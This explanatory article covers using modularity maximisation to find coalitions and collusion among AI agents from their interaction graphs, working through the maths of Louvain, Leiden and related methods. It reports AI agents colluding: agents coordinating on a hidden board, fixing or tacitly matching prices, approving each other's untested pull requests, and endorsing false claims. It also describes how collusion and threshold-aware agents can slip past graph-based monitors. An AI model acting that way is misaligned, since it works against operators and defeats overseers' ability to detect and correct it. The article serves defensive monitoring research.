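# Using modularity maximisation to detect coalitions among AI agents

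## What is a coalition of AI agents, and why look for one in a network?

Modularity maximisation is a method from network science for dividing a network into groups. Each possible division has a score, called modularity, which is high when more links fall inside the groups than expected by chance. An algorithm searches for the division with the highest score. Biologists use the method on networks of proteins, and sociologists use it on networks of friends. Researchers can also use it on networks of AI systems that exchange messages and hand each other work, to look for coalitions, which are sets of systems that act together for a purpose of their own.

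An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as sending messages or calling tools to complete a task. A tool call is an agent's request to a program, a service, a file store or another agent to do something and return a result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a deployment in which the company told swarms of up to 80 agents to write a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The agents ran for 12 hours, each on its own virtual machine, and shared a forum and a code repository. In the 80-agent runs, agents built on the older model Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into the shared code) and left most of them unresolved.

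In principle, one could find out which of the 80 agents really worked together by reading the forum and the repository's history, but this soon becomes impractical as the record grows. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed an incident in which thousands of agents turned a small wiki into a message board and posted to it about 18,000 times. In July 2026, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work separately found one another on a hidden board. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Outside investigators spent six days reconstructing what had happened. A language model can read a log of that size, but a person or model reading message by message still has to know which messages belong together.

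### From a log to a graph

The network approach first discards nearly everything in the log except who interacted with whom, and how much. It represents this information as an interaction graph, a network whose nodes are agents (sometimes also tools) and whose edges record interactions between them. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, treats such graphs as the standard way to represent a group, with each edge weighted by the type and intensity of the interaction.

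Suppose agent 7 in the game-building swarm sends agent 12 thirty messages and gets ten back. If direction doesn't matter, one edge of weight 40 joins them. Suppose agent 7's only other edges are one of weight 5 to agent 31 and one of weight 2 to agent 60. Its degree, the number of its edges, is 3, and its strength, the sum of their weights, is 47. An agent that sends one message to each of 47 others has the same strength but a degree of 47.

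A partition divides the nodes of a network into groups, with each node in exactly one group. Putting all 80 agents into a single group is a partition, and so is leaving every agent by itself. Modularity maximisation returns a partition, so when we use it to look for coalitions, it puts every agent in a group, even an agent that worked with nobody in particular, and it never puts an agent in more than one.

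### Team, community, coalition, collusion

Four things can produce a densely connected group in an interaction graph, and much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

A team is a set of agents that the operator assigned to work together, whether or not they communicate. In one version of the game experiment, the prompt specified which kinds of team the agents should form, including core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In another, the prompt named one agent as chief executive and instructed the others to take assignments from that agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists several such designs, including one in which an orchestrator gives bounded subtasks to subagents.

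A community is a set of nodes with more edges among themselves than a stated null model predicts. The null model is a rule for how many edges to expect between two nodes if there were no groups. In the game experiment, agents built on the older models worked on the same sets of files, and their pull requests often conflicted. Anthropic did not report which agents dealt with which, so the rest of this example is invented, as are the next two. Suppose twelve agents keep changing the same file, their changes collide, and they trade forum posts to sort out the conflicts. The twelve form a dense cluster in the graph. The term "community" describes only the graph, and each agent may want only to get its own change in.

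A coalition is a set of agents that coordinate to advance a goal of the set, whether or not anybody assigned them to work together. Five agents, some of them programmers and some artists, might agree that the game should be about sea trade, split the work and back each other's proposals on the forum. That is a fact about behaviour, and there need be nothing wrong with it. (The baseline prompt in the real experiment simply told agents to form teams and work with each other. Whatever groups came of it were closer to coalitions, in this sense, than to assigned teams.)

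Collusion is coordination by a coalition against the interests of the operator or other parties. If the same five agents approve one another's pull requests without testing them, so that more of their work counts as finished, they are colluding. The edges in the interaction graph may look the same as before, with forum posts and approvals among the five agents, because the graph doesn't record whose interests are harmed.

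Other writers draw these lines in somewhat different places. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, start from a task with an intended objective F that all the agents should jointly maximise. A coalition of two or more agents is collusive, by their definition, if its choices produce an outcome x that falls short of the reference outcome x\* by at least some amount Δ:

F(x\*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

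Since nobody can guarantee the true optimum in practice, x\* stands for what the system produces in normal operation. This definition is useful because it depends on damage, which an auditor can measure, rather than on intent. It also separates talk from action, which matters because the same study found agents that planned in text to collude and then often chose harmless actions. A graph of their messages would show the planning whether or not they acted on it.

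Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe collusion as generally secretive cooperation at the expense of others. They repeat an old distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they don't. Tacit collusion is a problem for graph-based detection. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game as rival sellers with identical costs. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. A graph of direct messages between the sellers with no direct channel has no edges, and so no community to find.

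The opposite mistake is to treat similar behaviour as evidence of coordination. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online together each created a branch of the code with exactly the same name. They ran on the same model and faced the same situation, which is enough to explain the match. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) point out in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* that shared training data, prompts or rewards can produce similar outputs in agents that have no influence on each other. They define a coalition by the coupling of agents' internal states, which is a stricter criterion than coordinated behaviour and harder to observe.

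### The case for looking at structure

If a graph can miss collusion and can't tell it from honest teamwork, why bother? One reason is that the graph needs only metadata: sender, recipient, time, name of the tool. An operator can compute it without reading a single message, and this has some value when the messages are uninformative. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested their detectors on one environment in which agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Their own remedy is to read the models' internal activations. That takes access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model through an interface usually lacks. It does have its own message logs. (Metadata is no cure-all here, since colluders who signal through ordinary public moves may leave an ordinary-looking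 graph.)

Speed is another reason to look for coalitions in a network. The standard algorithms finish in seconds on a graph of a thousand nodes, so an operator can rerun them every hour and save the time-consuming reading for the groups they find.

Modularity maximisation also doesn't require the number of groups in advance, as older methods that cut a network into parts do. The method of Berg and colleagues splits the agents in two, then splits each half again, and uses thresholds to determine when to stop. Finding the number along with the groups is convenient in a live deployment, where nobody knows how many coalitions there are, if any, but the number may be wrong.

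Probably the best reason to look for coalitions is that checks on single agents can pass every member of one. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude subagents. Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign because each subtask looked harmless. Anderson also argues more generally that safety properties often fail to carry over from the members to the group. In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler tactic, in which malicious agents endorse each other's false statements until an honest agent gives in. Each endorsement looks like ordinary agreement when viewed alone.

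The unit to examine is therefore a set of agents. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, a count that Rose and colleagues use when they weight all candidate groups equally. That makes 1,013 groups for ten agents and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the 80 agents of the game experiment, which is too many for an auditor to test one by one. The auditor needs a short list of candidates, and partitioning the interaction graph is a way to get one that takes little computation. On this view a community is a place to start looking, which is a more modest claim than that a community is a coalition, and much easier to defend.

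### The proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose watching agents' interaction graphs. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear spread across many agents, none of which has it alone. In their small-scale example, one agent searches for filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and an orchestrator that could do none of this by itself combines the results into a financial report.

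A developer who tests models one at a time would not notice such a collective forming. The paper therefore calls for monitoring the interaction graph to find sub-graphs that "may be solidifying into an intelligence core". The sign would be a stable sub-network through which a lot of information flows, considered alongside other evidence, such as sudden jumps in the problems the collective can solve or a build-up of resources. Elsewhere, the paper suggests searching the network of transactions between agents for collusion, such as payments that run in a circle or price-fixing within a cluster of supposedly independent sellers. It also predicts that interactions will be too fast for human overseers, so software would have to monitor them.

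An intelligence core differs from a coalition in that the term concerns what a group can do. A well-run team that the operator assembled on purpose might therefore qualify as an intelligence core. The first step in detecting either one is to find a cohesive set of agents in a large graph.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that methods for extracting sub-graphs come from the study of human social networks and may need extending before they suit agents. Such methods take little account of whether members' skills complement each other, though this is what matters most in a core. Agents, unlike most people in a friendship network, may also be deleted and restarted, run as several copies, or create subordinates to act for them. If an agent restarts under a new name, it becomes two nodes, and its history splits between them. The paper also raises a problem with monitoring in general, which is that advanced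 agents will likely learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers hidden and changing. They say that many of their measures still need to be developed, and they do not settle on modularity or any other particular algorithm.

### Has anyone tested modularity for this?

To test directly when a community found by modularity corresponds to a coalition, an experimenter would need to know who the coalition members are in a deployment, build a graph from its ordinary logs, and compare the communities in that graph with the known coalitions. Non-exhaustive searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no published study that does this for AI agents.

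The closest study is an experiment by Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They had groups of 9 to 25 agents play voting games with a common goal, and weighted the edge between two agents by how often one adopted the vote the other had just sent it. They then ran the Louvain method, a widely used algorithm for maximising modularity. When agents could see a label naming each other's model family, true or false, the communities matched the labels well beyond chance in all 24 experiments. When the labels were hidden, none of 12 experiments showed such a match with the true families. This is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a real division among agents. However, the agents were divided by label, and the researchers did not check whether those with the same label were pursuing a goal of their own. The edge weights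 were also based on agreement, which message counts do not measure.

Two other studies did plant coalitions and look for them, by different means. Berg and colleagues recovered groups they had built into small trained networks through shared rewards. They built their graph from the agents' internal states and divided it with a spectral method. Tao and colleagues built theirs from messages, with edges representing expressions of support. They applied an algorithm that allows communities to overlap, then asked trick questions designed to make the suspects reveal themselves, and detected colluders with up to 88 per cent accuracy. Their standard set-up had only two colluders among five agents.

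## What does modularity measure, and how is the highest-scoring division found?

In *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004), Newman and Girvan described a way to divide a network by deleting its edges one at a time, starting with those that lie on the most shortest paths between nodes. These edges tend to run between groups, so deleting them splits the network into its groups and eventually into single nodes. The procedure produces a long series of partitions, even for a random network, and does not indicate which one to choose. Newman and Girvan introduced modularity as a score for making that choice. Researchers later dropped the edge deletion and searched for the highest-scoring partition directly.

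Newman and Girvan's modularity score is the share of edges that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall inside the same groups by chance. Without the subtraction, putting every agent in one group would always get the highest possible score, because every edge would fall inside that group.

### The formula, on eight agents

Suppose eight agents form two teams, agents 1 to 4 and agents 5 to 8. Every pair of teammates has exchanged messages, and agents 4 and 5 are the only pair to have done so across teams. The interaction graph has L = 13 edges, with six in each team and one bridge between them. Agents 4 and 5 have degree 4 and the others have degree 3. The degrees add up to 26, or 2L, because every edge has two ends.

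The standard null model, called the configuration model, gives the number of edges we should expect between two agents by chance. It keeps every agent's degree and randomises everything else, as if we cut each of the L = 13 edges in half and tied the 2L = 26 loose ends together at random. Agent i has kᵢ ends, and each is tied to one of agent j's ends with a probability of about kⱼ/2L, so we expect kᵢkⱼ/2L edges between the two. That is 9/26, or 0.35 of an edge, for agents 1 and 2, and 16/26, or 0.62, for agents 4 and 5. (The exact denominator is 2L − 1, because an end can't be tied to itself, but the difference is negligible on larger graphs.) An edge between two busy agents is therefore weaker evidence of a group than an edge between two quiet ones, which is useful when an orchestrator messages everybody.

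Modularity adds up the difference between actual and expected edges over all pairs of agents in the same group:

Q = (1/2L) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − γ kᵢkⱼ/2L] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins agents i and j, and 0 otherwise. Agent i's group is cᵢ, and δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if i and j share a group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs in the same group contribute to the sum. The resolution parameter γ multiplies the null-model term, and ordinary modularity sets it to 1. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each edge twice, and dividing by 2L turns the total into a share of all edges.

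For the first team, the Aᵢⱼ terms add up to 12, because each of its six edges is counted twice. The team's total degree is 13, so the expected terms add up to 13 × 13/26 = 6.5, leaving a surplus of 5.5. The other team has the same surplus, so Q = (5.5 + 5.5)/26 ≈ 0.423.

That calculation needed only two numbers for each team, and the same holds in general. If group c has L_c internal edges and total degree K_c, the formula becomes a sum over groups:

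Q = Σ_c [L_c/L − γ (K_c/2L)²]

For the two teams this gives 12/13 − 1/2, which is again 0.423. Other partitions of the same eight agents do worse:

| Partition | Share of edges inside | Share expected | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two teams | 0.923 | 0.500 | 0.423 |
| Agent 4 moved to the other team | 0.769 | 0.547 | 0.222 |
| All eight in one group | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Every agent alone | 0.000 | 0.127 | −0.127 |
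| {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 7, 8} | 0.308 | 0.500 | −0.192 |

Q can range from −1/2 up to, but not including, 1. It equals −1/2 when there are two groups of equal total degree and every edge runs between them. If k groups of equal total degree have no edges between them, Q is 1 − 1/k, which approaches 1 as k grows. The best partition never scores below 0, because putting every agent in one group always scores exactly 0. Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong groups typically score about 0.3 to 0.7.

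For a weighted graph, Aᵢⱼ becomes the weight of the edge, kᵢ the strength of the agent and L the total weight. The weights can change which partition scores highest. Suppose agents 4 and 5 exchange four messages while every other linked pair exchanges one. The two teams now score 0.250, but putting agents 4 and 5 in their own group scores 0.275, so maximising modularity would identify two agents who merely pass messages between their teams as a community.

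Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, credit the parameter γ to the physicists Reichardt and Bornholdt. Raising γ gives more weight to the null-model term, which favours smaller groups. In the unweighted example, the two teams remain the best partition for any γ between about 0.15 and 2.17. Below that range, a single group of eight scores highest. Above it, agents 4 and 5 separate from their teams first, because their higher degree raises the number of edges expected between them and their teammates under the null model. Above 2.89, the best partition puts every agent in its own group.

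γ mainly controls the average size of the groups, so an operator looking for coalitions of, say, three to ten agents cannot rely on it to keep every group within that range. In *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities*, Silva, Aref and colleagues (2026) varied γ on a network of 1,015 brain regions and found that group sizes differed widely at almost every setting. At γ = 0.4, the middle half of the groups ranged from roughly 200 to 500 nodes. They propose setting a minimum and a maximum size directly, and have added this option to a public software package. The option subtracts a penalty from Q for groups outside the limits and increases the penalty until no such groups remain.

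### Why the best partition is hard to find

A laptop can score all 4,140 possible partitions of eight agents, but the 80 agents in Anthropic's game-building experiment have roughly 10⁸⁷. *Maximizing Modularity is hard*, by Brandes, Delling and colleagues, first circulated in 2006 and proved that the problem is NP-complete. An algorithm that quickly found the best partition of every graph would therefore also quickly solve a large family of other difficult problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

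Their proof starts from the problem of dividing numbers into sets with the same sum, such as dividing 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 into two sets. This is easy with six numbers but becomes intractable with many numbers and many sets. Brandes and colleagues build a graph with one large, fully linked cluster for each set and one extra node for each number. Each extra node has edges to every cluster, and nodes for larger numbers have more edges. They show that in the best partition each group consists of one cluster plus some of the extra nodes. All such partitions have the same share of edges inside groups, so they differ only in the squared term, which is smallest when the groups' total degrees are equal. Finding the best partition therefore also solves the number problem.

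According to *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018), it is hard to find even the best split into exactly two groups, or a partition guaranteed to be within any fixed factor of the maximum. These results concern worst-case graphs, and an ordinary message log may be much easier. Still, most people who maximise modularity use heuristics, which are fast and usually find a good partition but don't guarantee how close it is to the best one.

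### The Louvain method, step by step

The most widely used heuristic is the Louvain method, from Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It relies on the fact that the effect of a small change to a partition is cheap to compute. If groups a and b have e edges between them and total degrees Kₐ and K_b, merging them changes modularity by

ΔQ = e/L − KₐK_b/2L²

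as Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write in slightly different notation. With L = 13, the denominator 2L² is 338.

Louvain begins with every agent alone, at Q = −0.127. It visits the agents one by one and moves each into whichever neighbouring group raises Q most, if any does. Suppose it visits them in numerical order and breaks ties by leaving the agent where it is if that is one of the tied options, and otherwise by choosing the lowest number. Agent 1 could join agent 2 or agent 3, both of degree 3, for a gain of 1/13 − 9/338 = 0.050, or agent 4 for a gain of 0.041. It joins agent 2, and agent 2 then stays where it is. Agent 3 has two edges to the new pair and joins it for a gain of 2/13 − 18/338 = 0.101. Agent 4 could cross the bridge to join agent 5 for a gain of 1/13 − 16/338 = 0.030, but joining agents 1, 2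 and 3 gains 0.124, so it joins them and completes the first team.

The second team takes a little longer to form. Agent 5 would lower Q by 0.077 if it joined the first team, so the algorithm pairs it with agent 6. When the algorithm reaches agent 6, pairing it with agent 7 adds more to Q than keeping it with agent 5 (0.050 against 0.041), so agent 6 moves and agent 5 is alone again. Agent 8 then joins agents 6 and 7. In the second round of visits, agent 5 joins all three, which raises Q by 0.124. No agent moves in the third round, and Q is now 0.423.

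In its next phase, Louvain collapses each group into a single node and runs the same procedure on the smaller graph. The example now has two nodes, each of degree 13, with one edge between them. Merging them would change Q by 1/13 − 169/338 = −0.423, so the algorithm stops. On a large graph, this phase can merge whole groups that no sequence of single moves would have joined. The two phases alternate until Q stops increasing.

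Blondel and colleagues ran the algorithm on a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. They also ran it on six months of calls among 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile phone company, which is closer to a log of agents' messages. Each edge was weighted by the number of calls. The algorithm had no information about language, yet in 35 of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, over 85 per cent of members spoke the same language. This is good evidence that communities in communication data can reflect a real social division.

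A smaller example with actual factions is less reassuring. In the 1970s the anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded friendships among the 34 members of a university karate club, which then split in two over a dispute about fees. Newman and Girvan's edge-deletion method, stopped at two groups, put all but one member in the right faction, with Q around 0.4. Louvain finds a partition with Q = 0.42, but it has four groups, so anyone who looked only for the highest score would have predicted a four-way split.

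### Leiden and the spectral method

Louvain can put nodes in the same community when nothing inside it connects them, a defect that went largely unnoticed for a decade. For example, a community might contain an orchestrator and two sets of subagents that never contact each other. The algorithm may later move the orchestrator to another community where it has more edges. Each remaining subagent still has most of its edges inside the old community, so no single move raises Q and the two sets stay together. The next phase collapses them into one node, after which the algorithm cannot separate them. In tests on six large networks, Traag and colleagues found that up to 16 per cent of Louvain's communities were disconnected in this way, and up to 25 per cent were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would have raised modularity. This is a serious error when looking for coalitions, because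 agents can be reported as a group when they have no contact within it.

Their Leiden algorithm adds a refinement phase between the moving and collapsing steps. Inside each community, it starts again from single nodes and merges them into subgroups, but only where a node is well enough connected to the rest of the community. It chooses at random among the merges that don't lower the score, favouring those with larger gains. It then collapses the subgroups, rather than the whole communities, into nodes, so that later moves can still split a community. Traag and colleagues prove that every community Leiden returns is connected. Running the algorithm repeatedly, each time from the last result, eventually gives a partition where moving any set of nodes out of its community would not raise the score. Repeated runs matter because, after a single run, Leiden had more badly connected communities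 than Louvain. Leiden is also faster, though the difference would not be noticeable on a graph of a few hundred agents.

The spectral method in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (Newman, 2006) puts the bracketed terms of the formula into a matrix, B, with entries Bᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2L. To split a network in two, it labels each agent +1 or −1 according to its group. Modularity is then proportional to the sum of Bᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ is agent i's label. Finding the best labels is hard, but if the labels can be any real numbers whose squares have a fixed sum, the best choice is the eigenvector of B with the largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find quickly. The signs of its entries give the two groups.

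In the example, the entries are 1 for agents 1 to 3, 0.79 for agent 4, −0.79 for agent 5 and −1 for agents 6 to 8. The signs match the two teams, and the smaller absolute values for agents 4 and 5, at the bridge, indicate that they are less firmly attached. To find more than two groups, one splits each half again, much as Berg and colleagues do with their graph of internal states. However, an early cut may split a group, and later cuts can't rejoin it.

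### How close do the heuristics come?

For small graphs, exact methods can check whether a division has the highest possible score. In *Exact computation of the network modularity with branch-and-bound*, Weng and Hahn (2026) fix the maximum number of groups and assign nodes one at a time. For each partial partition, they calculate the highest score that any completion could reach. If this is lower than the best score found so far, they discard all completions of that partition at once.

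The same reasoning shows by hand that the two teams are the highest-scoring partition in the eight-agent example. A partition that kept all 13 edges inside groups without putting any unlinked agents together would score 0.453, so no partition can score more. A partition that cuts no edge must put all eight agents together, and scores 0. Every other partition cuts at least one edge. Cutting the bridge lowers the score least, by 0.030, so these partitions can score at most 0.423, which is the two teams' score.

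On simulated graphs small enough to check every partition, Weng and Hahn's exact algorithm always found the maximum modularity. Louvain did well on graphs with two planted groups, but on those with three it consistently fell short of the maximum as the graphs grew. The exact algorithm's running time still rises exponentially with the number of nodes, so it isn't a replacement for Louvain.

Aref and Mostajabdaveh (2023) made a much broader comparison in *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms*. They took 104 networks with up to 2,812 edges, about half of them real, and found the true maximum with integer programming. This method uses a yes-or-no variable for whether each pair of nodes shares a group, and adds constraints to keep the answers consistent. For example, if nodes 1 and 2 share a group, and nodes 2 and 3 do too, then 1 and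 3 must also share it. Eight heuristics found an optimal partition in 43.9 per cent of cases on average. This somewhat understates how well the standard tools perform, because the average includes a few very poor performers, one of which returned negative modularity on 22 networks. Louvain and Leiden were among the four that came closest to the maximum score. The best heuristic, Combo, which can split and recombine groups as well as merge them, found an optimal partition for 90.4 per cent of the networks.

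Falling slightly short of the maximum often matters, because partitions with nearly the maximum score can be quite unlike the best one. On a network of Facebook friends, the Combo algorithm found a partition into 13 groups with a modularity of 0.7157709, while the maximum was 0.7157714, with 28 groups. Despite the different numbers of groups, these two partitions are similar, scoring 0.949 on a scale where 1 means identical. But elsewhere in the study, some partitions within 5 per cent of the maximum score had very little in common with any optimal partition.

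An operator with a modest number of agents can avoid this error. *Bayan Algorithm* (2022) describes a method that either finds the maximum or returns a partition with a guarantee of how far its modularity could be below the maximum. In Aref and Mostajabdaveh's tests, the method's strictest approximate setting took a median of two seconds. A swarm of 80 agents has 3,160 pairs, so even if most pairs had interacted, the graph would be about the size of the largest in that study.

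A better search helps only if the real groups have the highest modularity, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Aref and Mostajabdaveh cite a comparison in which exact maximisation recovered planted groups better than 30 other methods on two families of artificial networks. But when Silva and colleagues planted two equal groups in networks of 128 nodes, ordinary Leiden often found partitions with higher modularity than their size-limited version did. Those partitions matched the planted groups less well, except where the groups were too faint for any method to detect.

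### Many partitions score almost the same

The main reason to be cautious about any single partition is that many others score almost as high. Suppose there are ten teams of four instead of two, arranged in a ring, with one edge from each team to the next. The graph has 70 edges, and the partition into ten teams scores 60/70 − 1/10 = 0.757. Merging two neighbouring teams adds 1/70 to Q for the edge between them but subtracts 0.02, so Q falls by only 0.006. There are 123 ways to leave each team alone or pair it with a neighbour, and all of them score between 0.729 and 0.757. With only two teams, merging them lowered Q from 0.423 to zero.

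Good and colleagues show that this is general. For k groups of similar size with few edges between them, merging any two lowers Q by at most 2/k², and there are at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways to combine the groups. With 20 groups, a merge lowers Q by at most 0.005, and there are more than half a million possible combinations. They point out the odd result that the best partition gets harder to identify as a network becomes more modular. Many heuristics seem to do well because there are so many high-scoring partitions to find. Raising γ increases the penalty for merging, which eases the problem somewhat but doesn't remove it.

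Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of a bacterium's 482-node metabolic network and found that they disagreed substantially about the largest groups. The two largest groups alone accounted for almost half of the total disagreement. For an operator, this could mean that the membership of the biggest suspected coalition depends on the random seed.

They also warn that the maximum of Q grows with the number of groups. The ring of teams scores 0.757 and the original pair scores 0.423, although the teams in both are equally close-knit. An increase in Q after an operator adds agents therefore doesn't show that the agents have become more cliquish.

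### Repeated runs and consensus

The usual response is to run a heuristic many times, shuffling the nodes each time, and look for what the results share. Good and colleagues recommend combining many high-scoring partitions, and there are now several ways to do it.

Consensus clustering, which Lancichinetti and Fortunato introduced in 2012, records how often each pair of nodes ends up in the same group across runs, then finds groups in that table. The result may be a partition that no single run produced. Grassetti and Mastrandrea (2026), in *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy*, propose a simpler method, keeping the run that agrees best with all the others. They measure agreement by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts the pairs of nodes that two partitions both group together, subtracts the number expected by chance, and rescales the result so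 that identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. On small graphs, moving a single node can lower the ARI sharply. For example, two partitions of the eight agents that differ only in where they put agent 4 have an ARI of 0.49. Grassetti and Mastrandrea report that the partition their method selects is usually very similar to the consensus partition.

In *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection*, Morea (2026) decides how many runs are enough by keeping a running estimate of the chance that the next run will find a new partition, and stops when this chance is reliably low. He then separates the nodes into a stable core, whose members nearly always end up together, and a small ambiguous set. Holding the core fixed, he tries every placement of the ambiguous nodes. On a network of European research collaborations,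 this found partitions with higher modularity than repeated Louvain runs had found.

The division into core and ambiguous nodes is probably more useful to an investigator than the extra modularity. A list of agents that share a group in 99 runs out of 100, with a separate list of those whose group changes between runs, is a better guide to whose messages to read first than a single partition that presents every assignment as equally certain. Morea also found that rounding the edge weights to two decimal places instead of three could turn an apparently unique best partition into a tie among many. An analyst who bases the weights on rough judgements, such as how many messages a shared file is worth, can't justify three decimal places.

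Stability across runs does not prove that a group is real. When Good and colleagues repeated their test on a random graph with the same degrees as the bacterium's network, the largest groups varied less between high-scoring partitions than they did in the real network.

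## When does modularity miss a real group or report a false one?

The partition with the highest modularity can merge two real groups or split agents into groups where none exist. These errors come from the score itself, so a better search algorithm doesn't prevent them.

### Why small groups merge

By the formula in the previous section, merging two groups with total degrees Kₐ and K_b and e edges between them raises modularity whenever

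e > KₐK_b/2L

The right-hand side is the number of edges that the null model predicts between the two groups. It shrinks as the rest of the network grows, because each edge end then has more nodes it could attach to. Once it falls below 1, even a single edge between the groups exceeds this prediction, so merging them raises modularity. Fortunato (2007), in *Quality functions in community detection*, attributes this to the null model's implicit assumption that any node could link to any other. In a large network, most nodes interact with a few peers and have no information about the rest.

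Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, worked out how small a group has to be for this to happen. Suppose two groups have l internal edges each, one edge between them, and one edge each to the rest of the network. Both have a total degree of 2l + 2, so merging them raises modularity if (2l + 2)² < 2L, which simplifies to

l + 1 < √(L/2)

Modularity maximisation may therefore merge two groups joined by one edge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges, however close-knit they are. This is the resolution limit. In a graph with 100,000 edges, the threshold is about 224. A fully linked group of 21 agents has 210 edges, and the null model predicts 0.89 of an edge between two such groups, so one real edge is enough to merge them. Two fully linked groups of 22 agents have 231 edges each and stay separate. In a swarm of 80 agents with 1,000 edges, two fully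 linked groups of seven joined by one edge also merge.

The standard illustration is a ring of 30 cliques, each made up of five nodes that all link to one another, with one edge from each clique to the next. The obvious partition treats each clique as a group and has a modularity of 0.876, but merging the cliques into 15 neighbouring pairs raises it to 0.888. The ring of ten four-agent teams in the previous section is just small enough to avoid this problem. If an operator added five more teams, merging neighbours would raise modularity, even though nothing inside the original teams had changed. Fortunato points out that growth alone can change the communities found in a network.

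The threshold of √(L/2) applies to groups that are almost isolated. Groups with many edges between them can merge even when each has close to a quarter of all the edges in the network. Groups of very different sizes can also merge. In the graph with 100,000 edges, a five-agent clique with one edge to a large group and one edge elsewhere has a total degree of 22. Merging the clique into the large group raises modularity if the large group's total degree is below about 9,100, which corresponds to roughly 4,500 internal edges. Modularity maximisation could therefore miss a small coalition in a large deployment by merging it into a large group with which it has hardly any contact.

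Real networks show signs of the same problem. Fortunato and Barthélemy maximised modularity on five of them, then ran the search again inside each group. The second search split the 9 groups in a network of yeast genes into 57, and the 10 groups in a social network of 67 people into 21. They suggest that any group with fewer than about √(2L) internal edges may be several groups merged together, and that it should be checked by rerunning the search inside it. They warn that this check isn't safe to rely on, because it ignores every edge leaving the group.

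### Changing the resolution parameter

With the resolution parameter γ, merging two groups raises the score only if e > γKₐK_b/2L. In the ring of 30 cliques, any γ above about 1.36 keeps neighbouring cliques apart. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues showed in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that adjusting γ moves the threshold without removing it, and that no known principle determines the right value of γ.

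*Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows a more serious problem, that raising the resolution parameter γ also breaks up large groups. Suppose the members of a large group link to one another at random. The group should stay whole, but there is always a way to halve it that cuts fewer edges than most others. If the group has M internal edges and its members have k partners on average, the halving that cuts the fewest edges cuts about αM of them, where α ≈ 1/2 − 0.765/√k. This split raises the score once γ exceeds 2αL/M, where L is the number of edges in the whole network. Two small groups joined by one edge, with l internal edges each, stay merged until γ exceeds L/(2(l + 1)²). If the large group starts to split at a lower γ than the small groups need to separate, no value of γ gives the right answer.

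Suppose a graph with 5,000 edges contains two five-agent cliques joined by one edge, and a loose group of 200 agents that average 20 partners each. By these formulas, the large group splits at any γ above about 1.6 and the cliques stay merged at any γ below about 20.7, so both errors occur at any γ between those values.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato also tested this on artificial networks of 10,000 nodes with planted groups of 10 to 1,000 members. The groups were well separated, and two other methods recovered them well, but modularity misplaced at least 10 per cent of the nodes at every setting of γ. The partitions it found had higher modularity than the planted ones, so the errors did not come from a failed search. When the planted groups were closer in size, with 10 to 50 or 20 to 100 members, modularity with a well-chosen γ gave better results than either of the other methods. Tuning γ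 is therefore reasonable if the groups in a deployment are similar in size, but an operator usually won't know that beforehand.

### The Constant Potts Model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed comparing the edges in a group with a constant instead of a null model. Their score, the Constant Potts Model, can be written as

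Σ_c [L_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2]

where L_c is the number of edges inside group c and n_c is its number of nodes. Each linked pair in a group adds 1 − γ to the score, and each unlinked pair subtracts γ. Felipe, Avrachenkov and Menasché (2025), in *From Leiden to Pleasure Island*, who also interpret the score as a game between the nodes, describe this as a trade-off between having more friends in a group and having fewer strangers.

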